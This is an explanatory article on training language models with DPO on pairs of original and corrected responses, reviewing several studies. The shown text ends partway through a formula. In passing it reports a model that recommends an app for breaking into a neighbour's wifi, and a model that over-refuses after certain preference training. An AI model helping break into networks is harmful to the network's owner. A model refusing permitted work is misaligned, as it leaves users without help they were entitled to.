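# Training a language model on its own mistakes with DPO: building, checking and failing preference pairs of original and corrected responses

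## What a preference pair is and how DPO learns from it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response in each pair as better. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers, "The Suez Canal opened in 1859. It joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea." Digging began in 1859, but the canal didn't open until 1869. An editor rewrites the answer as "The Suez Canal opened in 1869, ten years after digging began. It joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea." The prompt and the two answers form a preference pair. The model's answer is the *original*, and the editor's version is the *correction*. In DPO, the better response is called *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*, so here the correction is chosen and the original is rejected.

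A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole response. In the notation of Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y^k \mid x, y^{<k})$$

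Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response of $L$ tokens, $y^k$ its $k$-th token, $y^{<k}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The product is tiny even for an ordinary answer, because there are so many ways to phrase one. It is therefore easier to add the logarithms of the token probabilities. A response with log-probability −30, for example, has a probability of about one in ten trillion.

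Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the correction. It minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over a set of good responses, which raises the probability of each token of the correction given the tokens before it. But the loss gives the same weight to "Mediterranean", which the model got right unaided, as to "1869". The loss also doesn't include the original response. Training on the correction lowers the original's probability only indirectly, because all the probabilities must sum to one, and may even raise it, because the two answers share most of their words.

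That is the reason to show the model the mistake as well. SFT teaches a specific response, token by token, while training on preferences compares whole responses and includes negative feedback about what to avoid (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the method, gives an example that fits corrections well. A model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers. Similarly, a model may have seen both 1859 and 1869 many times in connection with the canal, and training needs to change which one it gives as the opening date.

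### From preferences to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they set out to simplify. RLHF has two stages after SFT. The first fits a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score $r(x, y)$, and the second trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Fitting scores to comparisons takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

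$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.88 when $y_1$ scores 2 points higher. DPO relies on the fact that this probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

In the second stage the model maximises its average reward minus a penalty, beta ($\beta$) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, normally the one that came out of SFT. This problem has an exact solution:

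$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, more steeply when beta is small. The solution is of little direct use, because turning the right-hand side into probabilities means dividing it by $Z(x)$, its sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

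$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to one prompt carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it disappears when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What is left, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, is the *implicit reward*: how much likelier the response has become since training began, on a log scale, times beta. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the *margin*. The DPO loss is the negative log of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the observed preference, averaged over the pairs:

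$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\text{margin}), \qquad \text{margin} = \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

with $y_w$ (the winner) for the chosen response and $y_l$ (the loser) for the rejected one. No separate reward model remains, and the model generates no text during training. Each pair needs four log-probabilities, one per response from each of the two models. The reference model's pair never changes, so one can compute it beforehand, which according to Lambert halves the peak memory.

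The gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters (with its sign reversed), shows what the loss does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The terms in the bracket push the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward and small when the chosen response's reward is higher by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate.

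Both Suez answers begin "The Suez Canal opened in", and the model assigns those tokens the same probabilities in both because the preceding text is the same. Their terms therefore cancel in the bracket, and the learning signal begins at the year. Both answers also contain "It joins the Mediterranean", but those terms need not cancel because the text before them differs.

### A worked example

Suppose that beta is 0.1, and that before training the correction has a log-probability of −40 and the original −30. The original is then about 22,000 times as likely as the correction. In correction pairs, the original is usually more likely because the model wrote it, and sampling usually produces responses to which the model gives a fair probability. But the correction may already be more likely if the error came from chance in sampling, for example if the model gives 1869 a higher probability than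 1859 but sampling produced 1859.

None of this affects the starting loss, which is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or 0.693, for every pair, because the trained model and the reference model are identical at the first step and both implicit rewards are zero. After some training, the correction's log-probability is −38 and the original's is −34. The correction's implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, the original's is 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, and the margin is 0.6. The last row of the table shows the example slightly later in training, when the two answers are equally likely.

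| Stage | Log-probability of correction | Log-probability of original | Original likelier by a factor of | Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −30 | 22,000 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After training | −38 | −34 | 55 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Further on | −36 | −36 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

In the middle row, the margin is positive, so DPO ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still 55 times as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one. Training logs commonly show the share of pairs with a positive margin as "accuracy". On correction pairs, this accuracy can be very high while the model keeps making the mistake, because it measures change from the reference model, which was much more likely to give the wrong answer. The margin also doesn't show how likely each response is. Log-probabilities of −42 and −38 would give the same margin of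 0.6 and the same loss, even though the correction would be less likely than before training. This failure is common enough to need its own section.

Beta determines how far the difference between the log-probabilities must shift to produce a given margin. A margin of 1 requires a shift of 10 when beta is 0.1 and a shift of 2 when it is 0.5. A small beta therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the weight in the gradient shrinks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the common range.

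### What DPO would reach if training ran to the end

Pan and colleagues also worked out which model minimises the DPO loss, without assuming that Bradley-Terry holds. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution that the chosen responses come from and $\pi_l$ for that of the rejected ones. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

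With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its probability relative to a response equally common in both grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

Their proof sets a derivative of the loss to zero, but a result of Kim and colleagues gives a shorter argument. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the best model's ratio of $a$ to $b$ equals the reference model's ratio times $o^{1/\beta}$, where $o$ is the odds that $a$ beats $b$ in the data. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then $a$ is chosen and $b$ rejected with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse happens with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The odds are the first frequency divided by the second, which equals $\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)$ divided by $\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)$. Since this splits the odds into a factor for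 $a$ and a factor for $b$, the formula follows.

Corrections break the assumption of independence. The editor wrote "1869, ten years after digging began" in reply to one particular wrong answer, and the data contains no other comparison involving that sentence. The correction is also always preferred to its original, so the odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling no matter how large the margin gets. The final model therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The formula is still a fair guide to the direction of training. DPO amplifies whatever is more common in the corrections than in the originals, whether it is a fact or a turn of phrase.

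The exact solution also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen when it cannot. Its example has three possible responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the parameter to fit them, and the second response, which is the best, loses probability. The average reward ends lower than it began, even with unlimited data drawn faithfully from the true rewards. The proof is for large beta, where the model stays close to the reference, and a real network has billions of parameters rather than one. But the choice of comparisons in a dataset does matter,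 and a correction set compares each original only with its own correction.

Pan and colleagues also argue that the rejected responses hardly matter when the chosen responses are fixed, written in advance by people or a stronger model, and the current model generates new rejected responses throughout training. They show that, with a small beta, the DPO gradient is then close to that of SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is because every pair has a weight of about one half, and the updates that lower the probability of the model's own responses cancel out when each response is sampled as often as the model produces it. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers, this form of DPO scored 19.0 and 37.6, and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 18.7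 and 35.8.

In a correction set, the downward push on the originals should not fully cancel, because the set keeps only responses in which somebody found a flaw. Under the same approximations, the average push over these responses lowers the model's total probability of giving a flawed answer to that prompt. The originals are therefore worth keeping, and they are informative to the extent that someone selected them for being wrong. A dataset that pairs every response with a rewrite, whether or not the response needed one, loses much of that benefit.

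### Corrections compared with sampled pairs

DPO data usually comes from comparing responses rather than editing them. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, one samples two responses from the reference model, asks people which they prefer, and trains on the result. Lambert notes that most popular datasets now use a strong language model instead of people. In both cases, the *judge* only compares or scores existing responses. A correction needs a *reviser*, the person or model that improves the original response.

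A pair is *on-policy* when both responses are sampled from the model being trained. Pan and colleagues also count samples from a recent checkpoint. Text from any other source is *off-policy*. A correction pair usually combines an on-policy original with an off-policy correction, so the two responses start far apart in probability, whereas two samples from one model tend to start closer together.

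A correction can supply an answer the model would not have found, whereas a judge can only choose among the responses it is given. If the model dates the canal to 1859 in every sample, the judge ends up marking the better phrased of two wrong answers as the one to learn from. Pan and colleagues prove that if training could adjust each response's probability separately, which is an idealisation, DPO would give no push to a good response that never occurs in the data. A careful correction also changes little besides the error, while two independent samples differ in wording, length and order as well as in whatever the judge based its choice on. However, corrections take work to write, and the model may learn the reviser's style along with the facts.

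Some projects replace the original response entirely instead of editing it. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), which describes a system for researching and writing long illustrated reports, used about 8,000 human-curated work traces as the chosen side and the model's own attempts at the same tasks as the rejected side, with beta at 0.1. The final loss was 0.024, which for a single pair would mean a margin of about 3.7, so the model had learned to separate the two sides almost perfectly. The model's attempts were rejected by default, so the low loss is not evidence that they were worse.

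### Where DPO stands in current training

*WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical components of training after the initial phase on raw text. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the open model families Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go through them in that order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence, with 150,000 pairs and a beta of 5.0 for DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses one pass of DPO, on about 18,000 pairs, after an initial stage of learning from a teacher model. Its beta is also 5, but its implicit reward is an average over tokens instead of a sum, so for a response of 50 tokens this is equivalent to a beta of 0.1 with a summed reward.

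Other recipes use reinforcement learning instead of DPO. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1's recipe alternates SFT with reinforcement learning and has no DPO stage. Several large models from 2026 were built by training specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one model. Lambert judges that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons but is still widely used because it is simple.

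Few of these recipes train a model on its own mistakes. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines pairs picked by a GPT judge with pairs that contrast a strong model's response with a weak model's, and Liu and colleagues use the second kind. The rejected responses in those contrast pairs come from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from another developer, so their errors are not those of the model being trained.

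## Corrections written by people

Translators produced pairs of originals and corrections years before DPO existed. In post-editing, a machine translates a text and a translator then corrects the result, with instructions to make it publishable. The publisher usually keeps the post-edit and discards the raw translation. A developer who trains on the post-edits normally uses them as new SFT targets.

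In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping both the original translation and the post-edit, with the post-edit as the chosen response. They argue that post-edits are a more reliable source of preferences than rankings. Someone comparing two finished translations has to weigh fluency against faithfulness, terminology and formality, and they cite a 2018 experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues in which raters agreed less when ranking translations than when scoring them out of five. A post-editor doesn't have to make that comparison, because the editor sees a flawed text and writes something meant to be better, so the preference comes before the better text.

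Berger and colleagues tested the idea on public data, using 7,000 English–German items from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian items from Microsoft Office. The model was Tower-Base, an open multilingual model. Other systems had produced the raw translations, so the rejected responses contained real machine errors, but not Tower's own. They used IPO, a variant that trains toward a fixed margin between the two responses, to keep the margin from growing without limit. A second variant, dCPO, adds an SFT term for the post-edit.

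The table shows how often each model gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability per token than the raw translation, and how XCOMET-XXL, a neural quality metric, scored the model's own translations. Both columns are for test data.

| Training | German: post-edit likelier | German: quality | Russian: post-edit likelier | Russian: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 94.75 | 59.5% | 65.07 |
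| SFT | 61.7% | 97.01 | 57.2% | 93.55 |
| IPO | 68.3% | 97.18 | 62.3% | 72.90 |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.9% | 97.48 | 63.0% | 94.40 |
| SFT, then dCPO | 69.3% | 97.57 | 68.4% | 94.76 |

Before any training, Tower-Base favoured the post-edit in well over half of the pairs. This share would probably be lower if the mistakes were the model's own.

SFT greatly improved the translations, but it also raised the probability of the raw translations, which the model never saw in training. In Russian it raised them more than it raised the post-edits. IPO widened the gap in probability between post-edits and raw translations, but Tower-Base still could not translate into Russian. Before training, the model often translated the instruction instead of the source sentence, and reordering two improbable sentences leaves both improbable. SFT followed by preference training gave the best scores in both languages,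 significantly better than SFT alone. The advantage was about half a point in German and one point in Russian, measured only with automatic metrics. Even the best models assigned the raw translation a higher probability than the post-edit in about three pairs out of ten.

Translators left 6.4% of the German training items and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. An unchanged item can serve as an SFT target, but as a preference pair it contributes nothing to IPO training. Its two responses are identical, so the margin is zero whatever the parameters are, and the gradient is zero too.

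### Editing after feedback

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project, split the post-editor's work between people who judged a response and people who fixed it. Three to five annotators each wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful the response was and why, and the project kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed best. A separate group, instructed to act on the feedback, then edited the response and summarised the changes. The project excluded responses that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, or not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. The 14,461 edited responses therefore come from the middle of the helpfulness range. More than a dozen models wrote the originals, so a developer who used these pairs to train one model with DPO would mostly be training it on other models' mistakes.

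Some editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. The researchers had these tasks redone, which left a bad edit and a good edit of the same response. When they inspected the disagreements, the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. Wang, Zeng and colleagues blame the editors' incentives, since an editor who admits that a response has a serious problem must then fix it. The bad edits were on average 122 characters shorter than the originals, which fits this explanation because deleting text is easier than writing it.

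"Bad" here means only that the edit departs from the feedback. In one published example, a reviewer of an answer about destination weddings objected to a generic bullet point on "unique experiences". The good edit removes only that point. The bad edit also removes a point about the local economy and adds a paragraph on the legal formalities of marrying abroad, though a couple planning a wedding might well prefer it.

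The project used these edits to train an editor model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, that revises a response when given feedback. After SFT on them, the editor returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when given feedback about clear faults. Wang, Zeng and colleagues say the likely reason is that SFT scores each token separately. A human edit keeps most of the original's words, so a model that copies the original gets most of the tokens right.

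To stop the editor from copying, Wang, Zeng and colleagues built a second dataset, covering 3,274 responses, in which the good edit is chosen and the rejected side is either a bad edit or the untouched original, in equal numbers. The pairs with an untouched original have the same form as a correction pair in DPO, except that the prompt also contains the original and the feedback. They used the dataset to train a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning, after which the editor stopped copying. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the score of the whole system rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. Still, anyone who uses lightly edited text for SFT alone may run into the same copying.

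*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a process in which the same annotator ranks and edits responses. Meta's annotators compared two responses from different models, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change and having it write the correction. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked edited > chosen > rejected.

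Meta trained its reward model on all three responses. For DPO it used only the most recent batches, and at both stages it discarded pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen response only slightly or marginally better. In describing the DPO stage, Meta doesn't specify how it paired the edited responses. Pairing the edited response with the chosen one gives a true correction pair, in which the two differ only where the annotator saw room for improvement. Pairing it with the rejected one gives a wider quality gap, but those two texts started as outputs of different models and may differ in almost everything. Editing the chosen response also takes less effort, but it leaves the worse response uncorrected.

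### Experts who write the answer

When an answer rests on a mistaken premise, an expert may find it quicker to write a new answer than to correct the old one. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars spent about a year on questions involving Islamic ethics, theology and law. For each question, a scholar read answers from three models, including the one the project meant to align, and labelled each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. The project kept only questions with at least one unacceptable answer.

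The scholar then wrote the answer the model should have given, working from scratch, from one of the models' answers or from outside sources. The guidelines required the answer to be factually accurate and to follow agreed principles, such as distinguishing scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement. Colleagues reviewed the answer, and the project dropped questions the reviewers could not agree on.

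The dataset pairs each curated answer with every unacceptable answer to the same question, giving 5,386 pairs from 2,243 questions. The chosen response is labelled expert-authored in 91.0% of the pairs, and both responses come from models in the rest. The label is somewhat generous because, in the matching SFT data, the human-written category can include model answers that a scholar lightly edited. A language model also polished the grammar and formatting of all the finished answers in that data and translated them between Arabic and English.

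Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The first used an existing training recipe, the second added the scholars' answers to its SFT data, and the third also added the preference pairs to its DPO data. The three senior scholars then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred the second version to the first in 51.3% of judgments and the first to the second in 14.4%. They preferred the third to the second in 28.0% and the second to the third in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

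That is a disappointing result for the preference pairs, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. The new pairs made up less than 3% of the 195,000 pairs in the DPO stage. In this last comparison, the scholars' agreement on individual questions was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.036, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model had also already learned from the scholars' answers in SFT, so DPO could add little except the contrast with the rejected answers.

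An answer written from scratch can also be too unlike the model's own writing. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used refusals from a human-written collection as the chosen responses to unsafe requests and the model's own replies as the rejected ones. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their tokens low probability on average. Training on these pairs made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The side effects went away when the developers switched to refusals that the model wrote itself, under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to refuse.

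Sencar and colleagues saw no broad decline on standard benchmarks. Their model had already been trained on the experts' answers in SFT before DPO, and those answers were a tiny part of its training, which may explain the difference.

### Users who edit a draft

People who use a writing or coding assistant correct its drafts without being asked, instructed or paid, because they need a usable result, such as an email they can send. The application's log then holds the request, the draft and the version the user settled on. If the assistant is the model being trained, the draft can also serve as the original response in a DPO pair, because the model itself wrote it.

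*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from a log of model drafts and users' edits to them. The first uses SFT to imitate the edited version. The second runs DPO with the edited version as chosen and the draft as rejected. The third trains a model to predict how many changes a user will make, then uses reinforcement learning to produce drafts that need little editing.

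Their theory starts from an assumption about users. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who receives draft $y$ turns it into $y'$, and let $\pi_\star$ be the ideal model, the one that best trades off little expected editing against staying close to the reference model. The assumption is that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

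Edits more often produce responses to which the ideal model assigns higher probability. The pairs therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds in favour of $y'$ are proportional to how much less editing it would need than the original. This is a justification for using DPO even though the edited version depends on the draft and is not an independent sample.

However, the assumption is strong. The ideal model gives some probability to every response the reference model might produce, so a user who changes 1859 to 1869 would sometimes have to change 1869 back to 1859. That is plausible for a choice between "Hi" and "Dear", but much less so for a date.

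A second assumption is that the user has at least a minimum probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the ideal response. SFT imitates the edited drafts, which are still far from ideal if $\gamma$ is small. Its error bound therefore includes a term that no amount of data removes and that grows with $1 - \gamma$ and with the distance between the reference model and the ideal one. The bound for DPO has no such term, but the number of edits DPO requires rises steeply when the data poorly covers the responses the trained model might give. Learning from cost looks best when the cost is easy to predict. These are upper bounds, so they suggest when each method should do well but don't prove that one beats another.

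Misra and colleagues tested the predictions with simulated users. A Qwen 3 32B model received a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and edited a Llama 3.1 8B model's drafts to match. A thorough user applied the whole list each time, and a partial user applied only a random part of it. Each type of user provided 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained models' drafts, relative to draft length, so lower is better.

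| Method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT helped less when the training edits were partial, and on summaries it lost nearly all its benefit. On emails, DPO did equally well with edits from both kinds of user. But on summaries, DPO with the thorough user's edits did worse than no training, which the theory does not predict. Models trained with DPO, with or without the SFT term, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetition before scoring.

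The combined loss did much better than the alternatives on summaries but did not help on emails from the partial user. Misra and colleagues also tried keeping all three trained models and using an algorithm to choose among them based on how much the user edited. This was never the best in any column, but it avoided the worst results. They left out reinforcement learning because it was hard to implement, and their experiments included no human users.

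Real users' edits are noisier than those in either simulation. An edit is evidence that the user preferred the final version enough to spend time on it, but the final version may still be wrong. Suppose the answer about the Suez Canal had also claimed that the canal joins the Mediterranean to the Black Sea, and a user who needed only the date corrected the year and left the rest unchanged. SFT on the edited answer would train the model to repeat the false claim. DPO would reinforce it less, because the claim appears in both the original and the corrected response, so much of its effect cancels.

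Users also edit responses to suit their personal preferences. The simulated preferences included emojis and a question-and-answer format. A model that learns these from one person's log does what that person wants, but in a log pooled from thousands of people, such edits conflict, and a pair can easily have a label that most other users would disagree with.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Changing 1859 to 1869 alters one word, while turning a paragraph into bullet points alters dozens, so a model trained on the amount of editing will treat the wrong date as the smaller fault. An untouched draft is even harder to interpret, because the user may have been satisfied, in a hurry, or so unimpressed that they started again elsewhere. It yields no usable preference pair, which is harmless in DPO, but SFT would treat it as a good answer, and a model trained on the amount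 of editing would score it as perfect.

### Complaints without a correction

Most users of a chatbot never edit its answers. They complain, rephrase the question or ask for another attempt, which shows that the response was bad but doesn't provide a better one. In 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, 12% contained a sign of dissatisfaction and 5% a sign of satisfaction. GPT-4 assigned these labels using criteria it derived from conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or down.

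In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the reply that drew the complaint as the rejected response. For the chosen response, they showed the model in training the whole conversation, including the complaint, told it to do better, and sampled a new response. They did not check that the new response was better. They then repeated the procedure with fresh samples from the updated model.

Training began with a short round on 491 conversations in which ChatGPT revised its answer after a complaint and the user was then satisfied, the only real corrections in the data. Two rounds of DRIFT followed, on about 11,000 complaints. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%, and it had already reached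 42.1% after the 491 corrections. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the adjusted win rate fell from 45.8% after the corrections to 44.9% after the two rounds of DRIFT.

The complaints may account for little of the remaining gain. Sampling the chosen response without the complaint or the instruction made little difference, so the chosen response did not need to address the user's objection. Wang, Li and colleagues also ran the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses scored by GPT-4 and no user complaints. WildBench scores still rose, from 48.7 to 50.3 for the smaller model and from 55.1 to 59.3 for the larger.

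The rejected replies in the main experiment came from ChatGPT, not Qwen, so training may have worked mainly by moving Qwen away from another model's generally worse answers. Consistent with this, the smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds when the chosen replies were ChatGPT replies that had satisfied users and the rejected ones were Qwen's own.

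## Corrections written by models

A language model can rewrite thousands of flawed responses overnight, for much less than editors would charge. But a model that wrongly dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859 may well repeat the error when a developer asks it to correct the answer. The model learns something from a correction only if that correction draws on knowledge the model did not use the first time. That knowledge can come from a stronger model, written principles, a document, a judge's score, or a developer who knows what the model can and cannot do.

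### A stronger model edits the response

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled answers from the model they were training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revise them. Each revision became the chosen response and the original answer the rejected one. They call this procedure Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

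The prompt instructs GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer". The teacher should make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy every part that needs no correction. GPT-4-turbo first reasons about what to change and then writes the corrected answer, and only the corrected answer goes into the pair. The prompt also includes an instruction not to hint that the text is a revision. Without it, some chosen responses would probably contain phrases such as "the corrected figure is", and DPO would teach Llama to use them even when it isn't correcting anything.

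In the published example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama counts two Paris restaurants in one line and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo changes the two to a three and keeps the outline and the verdict, "Highly Relevant". It also adds a percentage, drops a closing question to the user and praises Paris as a culinary capital. The praise is unrelated to the table and probably comes from the instruction to be more engaging. A reviser could fix the count from the table or Llama's next line, without a stronger model's knowledge, but would have to know the date to fix the Suez answer.

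D'Oosterlinck and colleagues started from 32,000 prompts and kept about 29,000 pairs. They threw out revisions in the wrong format and revisions that changed the length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4-turbo misunderstood the task. Neither filter tests whether the revision is more accurate than the original.

They measured how similar the two responses in a pair were using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that appear in both responses as a percentage of those that appear in either. They also counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. The table compares CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same prompts.

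| Source of the pair | Jaccard similarity | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it (CLAIR) | 43.1 | 1,108 |
| Two answers from Llama, compared by a judge | 39.1 | 1,258 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo | 24.4 | 1,607 |
| Two answers from other models, compared by a judge | 18.1 | 1,203 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response in both the first and third rows, so the difference between them comes from asking it to edit a response rather than write a new one. The advantage over two samples from Llama is much smaller. The revisions also change more than you would expect from the prompt. If both responses have the same number of distinct tokens, a similarity of 43 means that about 60% of each response's distinct tokens also occur in the other. The average CLAIR revision takes more than a thousand character edits, compared with one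 for changing 1859 to 1869. Training on the CLAIR pairs still raised Llama's benchmark score more than training on any of the other three sets, though the loss used was not DPO's.

### The model revises its own answer under written principles

A model can sometimes correct its own answer if it is pointed to the fault. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. After each answer, they asked the model to criticise it against one principle, picked at random, and then to rewrite it accordingly. They repeated both steps several times, each time with a newly picked principle.

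In one of their examples, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When asked to critique its answer, the model says this is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and it advises against it in the revision. The model must already have known that breaking into a network is wrong, but its training had rewarded it for complying. A principle adds no facts and only gets the model to apply something it already knows, so the method suits faults that a model can recognise once it looks for them. It should help much less with false beliefs, because a model that has learned 1859 as the opening date can check its answer for accuracy and find nothing to change.

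Bai and colleagues found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were usually less harmful than the originals. For their larger models, asking directly for a revision worked about as well as asking for a critique first.

The first stage of Constitutional AI ended with SFT on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The reinforcement learning stage that followed used preferences between newly sampled responses rather than between an original and its revision.

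Once DPO existed, developers could use the discarded originals too. Huang, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face did this with a Mistral 7B model in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), using the revision as the chosen response and the first answer as the rejected one. These pairs need no extra generation, because the revision procedure has already produced both responses. However, if every prompt is a harmful request, nearly every chosen response will decline something, and DPO may make the model decline more often in general. The dataset therefore also needs ordinary requests.

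### Help that is then taken away

A developer can give a model help before it answers, such as instructions or a source document, instead of asking for a revision. The preference pair leaves out the help and contains only the user's prompt, a response written with the help and a response written without it, so the model learns to answer as though it still had the help. The model in *Index SLM Technical Report* wrote the refusals this way, with a system prompt as the help.

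The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the end point of DPO shows what such pairs teach. Write $h$ for the help, and suppose that the reference model writes both responses. Then $\pi_w$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, h)$, $\pi_l$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

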